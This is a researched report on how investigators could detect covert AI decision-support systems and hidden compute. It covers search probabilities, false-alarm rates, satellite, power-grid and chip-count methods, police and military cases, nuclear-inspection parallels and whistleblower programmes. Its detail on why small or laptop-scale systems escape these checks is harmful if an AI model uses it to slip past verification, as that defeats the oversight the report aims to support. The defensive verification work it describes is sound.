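Monitoring a declared system means checking whether its operator keeps to the rules. Finding a covert one is harder because investigators don't know whether it exists or where it is. Researchers who study how to verify international agreements on AI have worked out how hard it would be to find hidden data centres. Much of their reasoning also applies to decision-support systems, which can run on far less equipment.

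### What an inspector loses without a declaration

When a police force declares its patrol software, an auditor gets an approved purpose to compare its use against, a log of what officers did, a named official who has to answer questions, and usually a right to enter the building or copy the records. An auditor who suspects that the force is secretly scoring protesters has none of these for the suspected system. The force can hand over complete, accurate logs from its declared systems without revealing the covert one.

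Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows two terms from arms control for this difference. Correctness means that operators use their declared chips as they said they would. Completeness means that they have declared all their chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, likewise separates known organisations, which governments can agree to monitor, from projects that inspectors would first have to find.

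A clean audit is evidence about a particular system, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find or the searchers may have missed something. Searchers can test their methods on data centres they know about, but those may be easier to find than hidden ones.

### The arithmetic of a search

The chance of finding a covert system is the product of two other chances:

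chance of finding it = chance of looking in the right place × chance of recognising it there

If inspectors visit 2,000 of 20,000 possible sites at random, they have a 10% chance of visiting any particular one. If they would recognise a covert system 90% of the time, their chance of finding it is 9%. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 10%, whereas visiting twice as many sites would raise it to 18%. Recognition becomes the main limit when a system looks like ordinary office equipment. If inspectors would recognise it only 5% of the time, visiting every site in the country would still give them only a 5% chance of finding it.

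If there were five covert systems at different sites, the same inspectors would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of finding all five. A search can therefore show that operators are breaking the rules even if it misses most of the covert systems.

Inspections that are unlikely to catch covert systems may not deter their operators either. Parshall cites a standard result from inspection theory that a rational operator breaks the rules if the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. At a 9% chance, the penalty would have to be about ten times the gain to deter the operator.

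### Why most alarms would be false

Searchers would normally screen all the sites with a cheaper method, such as satellite images or electricity records, and visit the ones it flagged rather than pick sites at random. In an invented example, five of 20,000 candidate sites contain a covert system, and the method flags 90% of the sites that have one and 1% of those that don't.

| | Covert | Innocent | Total |
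|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5 | 19,995 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | about 200 | about 204 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 19,795 | about 19,796 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are real. Innocent sites are so much more common than covert ones that even a decent method with a low false alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags) produces far more false alarms than real finds. An auditor could do much better using the same method on the log of a declared system. If 1,000 of 50,000 police searches broke the rules, the method would flag 900 of those and 490 innocent ones, so about 65% of the alarms would be real.

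Catching more of the covert systems would barely help, because even if the method flagged all five, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 18%. A second test with the same error rates could raise it further, leaving about four covert sites and two innocent ones flagged, but only if the two tests' errors were independent.

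Each alarm needs following up, so about 200 innocent organisations would have to explain themselves or let inspectors in. Some would refuse, but in military and intelligence work a refusal is weak evidence of a covert system, because many of the flagged sites would be doing lawful secret work. Even if inspectors visited every flagged site, there would still be a 41% chance that the method had missed at least one of the five systems.

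In practice nobody would know that there were five. If there were only one, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Estimates of chip smuggling show how uncertain a hidden total can be. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates how many advanced chips smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. The researchers had indictments, press investigations and sellers' advertisements, but they still had to guess what share of the diverted chips anyone had detected, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Covert decision-support systems have left no comparable court cases on which to base even that sort of guess.

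### How detection gets harder as sites shrink

Researchers usually measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that draws about one kilowatt with its supporting equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well existing methods would find undeclared sites of four sizes.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment |
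|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling equipment on a very large scale | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

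The differences come mainly from cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have one. The packaged air-conditioning units that would cool 100 H100-equivalents are on 43% of all US commercial buildings, so an analyst searching for them would flag millions of shops and offices.

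Part of the evidence comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that could find one small site in three would still miss all four about one time in five. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If an operator is trying to hide it, they cannot rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected.

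Public researchers combine satellite images with other sources, even for giant sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute discovers AI data centres through sources such as company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then studies each one mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. For example, The New York Times alerted the institute to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked there for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Without the tip, they would have had to search a much larger area. They also note that Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

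### What chip counts leave out

Another approach is to count the chips and trace where they went. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of these to known owners, but had located the sites for only 15% of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

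These figures are less certain than they look, because nobody followed individual chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports, and it tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error in April 2026 that had inflated the holdings of "Other" owners by around one million H100-equivalents, which is about the total that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

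The share with a known location has since grown. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database lists 99 sites, from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. Most of the unlisted capacity is not secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and warns that it may be missing many below 100 megawatts, so a watchdog can't treat a site's absence from the list as a sign of secrecy.

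Smuggled chips are a more obvious source of hardware for a hidden project. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use, since it is legal to sell them inside China. The total hardly matters to someone looking for a covert decision-support system, because such a system might need only eight H100-equivalents out of, say, a million unaccounted for.

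### Can electricity use reveal a small site?

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site using 100 kilowatts around the clock would blend in with cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that never switch off. Parshall is more optimistic and claims electricity data could reveal a site with just 16 H100 chips if it has its own meter.

Such a site would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, or as much as 20 American households, so it would stand out on a residential street. It would be less unusual among businesses, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. But most use much less at night than during the day, while chips training a model run constantly. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a training site's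 would be close to 1.

How well this works depends on how many innocent buildings also have a very steady load, and Parshall's two sources give very different figures. In a sample of 796 real buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a typical load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, only seven or eight out of 492,000 did. A nationwide search would flag about 3,700 innocent buildings of that size if the sample is typical, but fewer than ten if the model is right. The sample is not nationally representative, and the model may leave out unusual buildings, so the true number could lie between the two.

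Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the electricity it sent out with the electricity its meters recorded, and cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site was using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The comparison worked because the growers were stealing power, which left a gap between the two figures, so it would not reveal an agency that pays its electricity bill.

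The method also fails if the chips are inside a much larger electricity user, such as a factory, because the meter shows only the combined load. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide a group of 16 chips. A very large training run, of 10^26 calculations, would need about 130 such groups to finish within two years. About 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group over those two years. This number is realistic, since American workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

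Training over many small sites gives inspectors many chances to find one of them, but a decision-support system may need only one site, which would take far more inspections to find. Finding a smaller training run that needed 13 groups would take about 24,000 inspections a year. If there were only one group to find, inspectors would have to visit 95% of all possible hosts, or about 112,000 a year for two years.

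Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory. But the government itself may be hiding a decision-support system. It may control the power company, and it can refuse to let survey aircraft into its airspace. A journalist can't demand an intelligence agency's meter readings. Journalists can buy satellite images, which don't require the government's permission, but satellites miss small sites.

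### How little hardware decision support needs

All of these studies are about developing AI, mainly training large models, and none tested methods on decision-support systems. Applying their findings to decision support is therefore an extrapolation. It is a cautious one for hardware, because decision support needs only inference (running a trained model to get answers), which takes much less computing power than training.

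Even some development work needs very little equipment. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Scher calls that amount "effectively undetectable". Scher did not study detection methods in depth, but knew of none that could reliably find every cluster that small. Developers who want to confirm that an idea works in a large model need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. An operator who downloads or steals a finished model can skip that stage.

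A small military trial shows how little hardware a decision-support system can need. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes an assistant built for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance images. The assistant finds relevant passages in the air force's manual and answers questions about them. It runs offline on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, using a language model that anyone can download.

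Dantas and colleagues gave the system and four analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions, based on the manual. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Three analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight, but they took 26.5 minutes on average. When the system also had to justify its answers, it took 20.3 minutes. A smaller model that fitted entirely on the graphics card got seven right in half a minute. The test covered basic knowledge and involved very few people, and the researchers have not yet measured whether the system helps analysts identify real targets. The test does show that an army can run this kind of software on a computer that fits in a rucksack.

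Other developers are working at a similar scale. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests of military decision-making, runs its smaller models on a gaming laptop to represent field conditions. The laptop's graphics processor draws about 150 watts, roughly an eighth of what an average American household uses. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that a model adapted for military work and running on the user's own device matched GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on a range of military tasks. The developers wrote the military tests themselves, so the result may not hold for every kind of work.

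No satellite or power company could identify a laptop. Chip counts would not include it either, because Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, and Epoch AI's figures cover specialised AI chips.

A laptop is enough to rank a few thousand names from files that a unit already holds. Some decision-support systems, such as Maven, are much larger, and software that analyses live video from a whole region needs a lot of computing power. An arrest or attack based on the laptop's list is just as harmful to the person targeted as one based on a larger system's output.

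### Hidden purposes in ordinary data centres

An operator may not need to hide any hardware. A ministry could run the software in a data centre that it openly uses for email and payroll, or rent space from a commercial provider. Searchers would find the building easily, and might already have it on a list, but they would learn nothing about the software from finding it and would have almost no chance of recognising the system.

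Epoch AI runs into a mild version of this problem. Even after analysing a site thoroughly, its researchers sometimes don't know which company is using it, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are often secret. Electricity data would not show what a model is used for. Parshall cites research in which the rhythm of a data centre's power use distinguished training from inference, but a model summarising complaints about potholes would draw power in much the same way as one summarising protesters' messages.

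More intrusive checks have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime for declared sites, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. These checks could reveal the training of a forbidden model, but they are much less suited to finding unlawful use of a permitted one. For that, an inspector would need to see what officials asked the model and what they did with the answers, and the operator holds those records.

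### Traces that hardware does not leave

Even a small decision-support system may be detectable once it is in use. A developer can train a model in isolation and keep it on a disk, but the system is useless until people give it information and act on its recommendations, and those activities leave traces however small the computer is.

A covert system still needs data, users and money, and each can leave evidence. Software that scores protesters might need telephone records or camera footage, and the telephone company may keep its own record of what the police requested. Users need accounts, instructions and somebody to call when the software breaks. The money has to come out of a budget, even if the entry is labelled only "analytical services". The system's decisions may also reveal it, because people who have been stopped, arrested or refused benefits can compare their cases, and a defence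 lawyer can ask in court why the police chose their client.

Studies of AI agreements support part of this argument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, argues that whistleblower programmes could work even if developers spread their training over many small clusters, as could chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next. Scher adds that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, which often creates a paper trail. Parshall points out that hidden sites need technicians, and perhaps electricians and internet providers, who might notice an unusual installation.

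Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. This is probably true of the technicians who run a single server, but the number of users depends more on what the system is for. A five-person unit can share one laptop, but a programme that selects 10,000 people for investigation needs many officials to investigate them.

But those officials may not know that software chose the names, and only people who know about a system can report it. If each person who knew had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 2,000 people would almost certainly come out. With 20 people the chance would be about 33%, and with five about 10%. Real chances are not independent, because loyalty or fear can silence a whole unit, and one person's decision to speak can encourage others. Even so, the smaller staffs that AI makes possible also make secrets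 easier to keep.

These traces also produce false alarms, because many agencies buy data and computing services for good reasons and most arrests have an ordinary explanation. But a document that states a system's purpose, or the testimony of someone who used it, is much more specific than a steady electricity load. Leaked documents revealed what Skynet did with Pakistani phone records, which nobody could have learned from the size or power use of a building. Less direct traces are usually scattered among organisations that have no reason to compare them. For example, the telephone company knows about the requests for data, the finance ministry about the payments, and the defence lawyer about the arrest.

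## How covert systems have come to light

Most of the known cases emerged when a reporter or researcher put scattered traces together. Some of the systems were covert, while others were secret only from the public or the people they singled out.

### Free software for the New Orleans police

In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement giving the city free use of Palantir's software. The police used it to search gang databases, jail phone calls, social media posts and the cards that officers filled in when they stopped people. An analyst followed the links between people and judged who was most likely to commit or suffer violence. The city drew up a list of about 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence.

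Type Investigations (2018), working with the technology site The Verge, found that only the mayor's office, the city attorney and the police seemed to know about the city's agreement with Palantir. Neither the president of the city council nor the chair of its criminal justice committee had heard of it. Even the two professors who had helped design the gang database did not know that it fed a forecasting program. Palantir donated the software, so the agreement never went through public procurement or appeared in the budget. The council had no power to approve police contracts, so the mayor may not have broken any rule by staying silent. But council members were responsible for overseeing the use of city data, and Palantir had access to a great deal of it.

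The courts did not expose the program either. A former police chief, Ronal Serpas, said Palantir's software had helped identify members of gangs such as the 39ers. When prosecutors tried an alleged member of that gang, Evans Lewis, they gave the defence more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir. Techdirt's *New Orleans' Secret Predictive Policing Software Challenged In Court* attributes the secrecy mainly to the software being free. That explains why the council did not know about the program, but not why the prosecutors' files did not mention it.

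The arrangement lasted six years, although parts of it were public. James Carville, a political consultant and paid Palantir adviser, praised the project on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir mentioned it in a 2015 report on its charitable work. The company's own presentations included no details about forecasts for individuals. The reporters learned about those forecasts from internal emails, city documents and an interview with Serpas.

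Two weeks after the story appeared, the New Orleans mayor's office said it would not renew the city's agreement with Palantir, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). A judge also allowed subpoenas for records about the software. The Lens' *Months after end of predictive policing contract* (2018) reported that by October the next administration was working on a new tool to identify high-risk residents. In December 2020 the city council banned predictive policing and facial recognition software, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the American defence lawyers' association NACDL.

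New York's police also used Palantir. The city comptroller knew of the contract but withheld it from the public for security reasons, and nobody brought it to the council for approval. The contract became public when someone leaked documents to BuzzFeed. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which the city paid for and adopted police surveillance systems without the usual public oversight.

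### Facial recognition alerts in the same city

In 2022 the New Orleans council allowed the police limited use of facial recognition. They could search for specific suspects in violent crimes by sending a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. They could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool", and they had to report their searches to the council.

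From early 2023 officers also received alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former policeman, Bryan Lagarde. It had more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones, and the officers decided whether to make an arrest. Project NOLA claims that its cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests.

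The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the police had included none of these cases in their reports to the council. This is the clearest example of a covert system, because the police had a duty to report to the council and left out the relevant facts. Officers also did not mention facial recognition in most of the arrest reports that the newspaper could examine in detail.

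The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April a police captain identified the alerts as a possible problem during a review, and the chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn them off. It is unclear whether the newspaper's requests prompted the review. The reporters confirmed how officers had used the alerts by comparing police and court records with Facebook posts in which Project NOLA advertised its successes. In one case the police wrote in their report only that Lagarde had helped to identify a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA wrote on Facebook that facial recognition had identified the man and later located him in the French Quarter.

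Some officials argued that the police had not broken the rules because the city neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. The district attorney compared Lagarde's alerts to a tip from a resident looking out of her window. The comparison would be reasonable if Lagarde had always acted unprompted, but detectives also sent him pictures and asked him to help find people.

The practice continued after the pause. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through public records requests. Officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025, seven months after the chief's order. The police dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that sending such a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the American Civil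 Liberties Union, presumes that the practice continued into 2026. That is plausible but unproven, since Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

The council had meanwhile considered making the system legal. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes a proposed ordinance that would have authorised its continued use. According to Stanley, the council refused to pass such a law.

### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

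The Israeli army was open about its general interest in AI targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that its representatives called the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 "the first AI war", and that press reports that year named three decision-support systems, including Gospel but not Lavender.

Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from insiders. In April 2024 +972 Magazine (2024) published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that marked people as suspected militants, and said the army treated its results almost like human decisions. In an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The program reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%, according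 to GZERO Media's *Israel's lethal AI*. If that rate applied to the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The army rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

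The army and the officers disagree about what the software did. They may disagree less about human review, because the army described its directives and the officers described what they did in practice. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives. The testimony of six insiders is strong evidence that something was wrong, but they spoke anonymously and to one investigation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

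Lavender was secret from the public, and it is unclear how long the army had used it. None of this establishes that the army hid the program from its own overseers.

A later investigation had a more immediate result because it involved a supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, after +972 Magazine revealed that the army was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Those calls could feed a decision-support system, though storing them is not itself decision support.

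### Taking apart the Xinjiang police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects information about people in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, from cameras, checkpoints, official records and home visits. It gives officials the names of people to investigate, and police have sent some of those people to political education camps.

Much of the early evidence was public. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to build a system for predicting terrorism. Starting that August, the regional police posted procurement notices that named the platform and described its data sources. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) combined these notices with reports by local officials and interviews with people who had seen the software in use.

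These sources gave little detail about why the platform flagged a particular person. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and later hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. A person who knew the app recognised screenshots of it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the resulting report, shows that the app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as avoiding the front door. The app also directed officers to investigate the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number.

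Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it could not see real cases or recreate every page. The code showed what the designers wanted officers to look for, but not how often officers acted on each sign. The researchers needed testimony from former residents to learn that.

Most of the people the platform was used to judge did not know about it. China's police answer only to the Communist Party, so there was no outside overseer to hide it from. Human Rights Watch called on the government to shut the platform down, but exposure gave nobody inside China the power to force it to. CETC had not answered the group's letter when the findings were published.

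### Which routes worked

| Case | Hidden from | Time before exposure | First exposed by | Confirmed by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir in New Orleans | City council, defence lawyers, public | 6 years | Journalists | Emails, city documents, a former police chief | The city did not renew the agreement |
| Live facial recognition alerts in New Orleans | City council, defendants, public | About 2 years | Journalists, while an internal review was also under way | Police and court records, Facebook posts, the police chief | The chief paused the alerts |
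| Continued facial recognition after the pause | City council, public | At least 7 months of use | A researcher's records requests | Officers' emails | The police dismissed the complaint |
| Lavender | Public | Unclear | Six intelligence officers, through a journalist | Partly confirmed, since the army admits to a database | The army disputed the account |
| Xinjiang platform | People it judged | About 18 months from the first procurement notices to the first Human Rights Watch report | Procurement notices and interviews | Analysis of the app | No known change to the platform |

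Insiders gave the best evidence of how people used a system. Contracts and computer code could not have shown that an officer spent 20 seconds on a target. But an anonymous insider's claims are hard to check, so readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of the source.

Procurement records revealed the system in Xinjiang, which the police bought openly, but not the one in New Orleans, which involved no purchase. The Los Angeles police obtained Palantir's software through a charitable foundation, which also avoided the usual purchasing process. The Post had earlier found that officers in Austin and San Francisco evaded local bans on facial recognition by asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them. An auditor who reads only an agency's own contracts would miss the arrangements in all four American cities.

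None of the cases first came to light through litigation. A defence lawyer can demand records about a program only after learning or guessing that it exists, and the 60,000 pages in the Lewis case contained no hint of it. Once journalists had named Palantir, lawyers could ask a judge for specific documents. Records requests also depend on knowing what to ask for. Wollenweber knew whose emails to request because the Post had already named Project NOLA, and even then the police became slower to reply.

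Technical analysis produced the most precise account of a system's functions, but only after somebody had supplied a copy of the system. Journalists mostly combined the other routes, persuading insiders to talk, requesting records and comparing what different organisations had written about the same event.

Publicity also helped expose these systems. Carville, Project NOLA and CETC had each boasted about part of a system before anyone investigated it, and Palantir used its work in New Orleans to seek a contract with Chicago's police. Suppliers want customers and charities want donors, so both have a reason to advertise, but a small unit that builds a tool for its own use does not.

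### The systems missing from the table

These cases show that a route can expose a system, but not how often it does. The table would look the same whether investigators had found half of all such systems or one in a thousand. Counting successes is also not enough to rank the routes, because nobody has recorded how many insiders stayed silent or how many records requests found nothing.

The cases that came to light were probably the easier ones to detect. Each system had many users or selected many people, and the three New Orleans cases occurred in a country with public records laws and a free press. The periods of secrecy are also misleading, because the table leaves out any system that has stayed hidden for 15 years. Only the New Orleans cases involve a system that officials clearly kept from an elected body with some responsibility for overseeing it. There is therefore much less evidence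 about covert military systems than about secret ones.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have more experience with covert programmes. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it not to build nuclear weapons and to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). During the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel against Iraq's declarations. They found the fuel Iraq had declared and saw no sign of a weapons programme.

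Iraqi scientists were meanwhile trying to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The government also built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya and began another at Ash Sharqat. The inspectors routinely checked declared material and had little information about anything else. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections of other places, but did not use it to look for secret sites.

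After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and accept far more intrusive inspections. That June inspectors, guided partly by American intelligence, photographed lorries carrying away equipment that used large magnets to enrich uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in July. In September inspectors found documents in Baghdad that described work on designing a nuclear weapon.

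*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove governments to greatly strengthen the inspection system. Iraq's case showed that accurate accounts of declared material were no evidence that a country had declared everything.

The main legal result was the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing arrangements with the IAEA. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. It widened both the information inspectors receive and the places they can visit:

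| | Before | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, factories that make parts such as centrifuge components, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors go | Mostly agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations where they need to resolve a question |
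| Notice | Usually arranged in advance | Normally 24 hours, or as little as two if inspectors are already at the site |
| Evidence they collect | Mainly measurements of declared material | Also swabs that can pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium |

A government can still shield commercial and security secrets during a visit, and the protocol applies only to countries that have agreed to it. The IAEA also depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites.

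Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of this system, whereas the older version had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, though there have been only a few known attempts to seriously violate any of the strongest nuclear agreements. Like the table of exposed software, the record would also leave out anything that was never discovered, such as a hidden plant.

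### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The New Orleans police reports resemble the accounts at Tuwaitha. Police records given to the council showed that approved facial recognition searches had led to one arrest since October 2022. That figure may have been correct, but checking it would not have revealed the 34 arrests that Project NOLA claimed. In both places, overseers needed information from outside the declared process before they could ask the right question, and then needed access to records or buildings that the operator would have preferred to keep closed.

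Uranium enrichment and AI software leave very different physical evidence. Enriching uranium takes scarce material and specialised equipment, and radioactive particles can remain on a wall or floor after the operator has removed the machines. Software leaves no such particles, and an operator with even two hours' notice could copy a model to a portable disk and wipe the original. The server left behind might have many innocent uses. Baker's lessons for AI concern training models on thousands of specialised chips, a much larger activity than ranking names on a laptop.

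Violations are also easier to define in the nuclear case. If a country has promised to declare its nuclear material, a secret enrichment plant is a violation however its scientists intend to use the uranium. Finding a language model proves much less, because the violation may lie only in how officials used it.

Nuclear inspectors also have a right of entry, which none of the texts on military AI provides. Iraq accepted searches in 1991 after losing the Gulf War, and countries that adopt the Additional Protocol accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

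Copying software can help investigators as well as operators. Human Rights Watch was able to have an app from Xinjiang reverse-engineered in Berlin, whereas nobody could have smuggled an enrichment plant out of Iraq for study. Officers also write to one another about the software they use, and deleting the program does not delete those messages. Wollenweber did not need access to Project NOLA's servers to learn that the police were still using them, because the officers' requests were in the department's email.

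## Ways to search for covert systems

Most of the proposed search methods come from research on future treaties about large AI models, not from work on decision support. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose consent they need. Scher lists 28, including eight for covert projects, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find such projects. That is probably true of decision-support systems too, because a small one may have no distinctive hardware, but some people will always know about it.

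| Method | Signal | Whose consent it needs | Precedent | Could it find a small system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Insiders' testimony and documents | Nobody's, though they work better if the operator cooperates | Rewards from the US securities regulator | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews | Admissions and contradictions | The operator's or its government's | Chemical weapons inspections | Yes, if interviewers reach the right people |
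| Intelligence gathering | Informants and intercepted messages | Nobody's | Arms control since the 1970s | Yes, if an agency has a reason to look |
| Procurement and financial records | Payments for data, software and staff | The record holder's, or a court order | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | Sometimes |
| Suppliers' account records | Who uses a model, how much and for what | The supplier's, or a court order | Cloud companies' checks for misuse | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's service |
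| Chip tracking | Chips missing from their declared location | Chip makers' and owners' | US checks on exported arms | No |
| Satellites and power records | Cooling equipment, steady electricity use | Nobody's for satellites, usually the power company's for its records | Nuclear monitoring | Rarely |
| Short-notice inspections | Equipment, files and logs | The host government's, given in advance by treaty | Chemical weapons treaty, never used | Yes, if inspectors know where to go |
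| Inference from outputs | Patterns in text or decisions | Nobody's if the data are public | Estimates of machine-written text | Perhaps, if it affects many people |

### Rewards and protection for people who report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people for information about fraud. If someone volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must award them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. It has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three whistleblowers who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. They shared $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

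Rewards also attract many useless tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people, and more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. The SEC turned down 275 people who claimed awards and barred five for making frivolous claims.

A watchdog looking for covert government systems could not simply copy the SEC's formula, because a ministry that hides a system may never pay a fine from which to take a percentage. In 2025, one SEC whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender. A fixed reward from a separate fund would avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations, which would discourage false ones.

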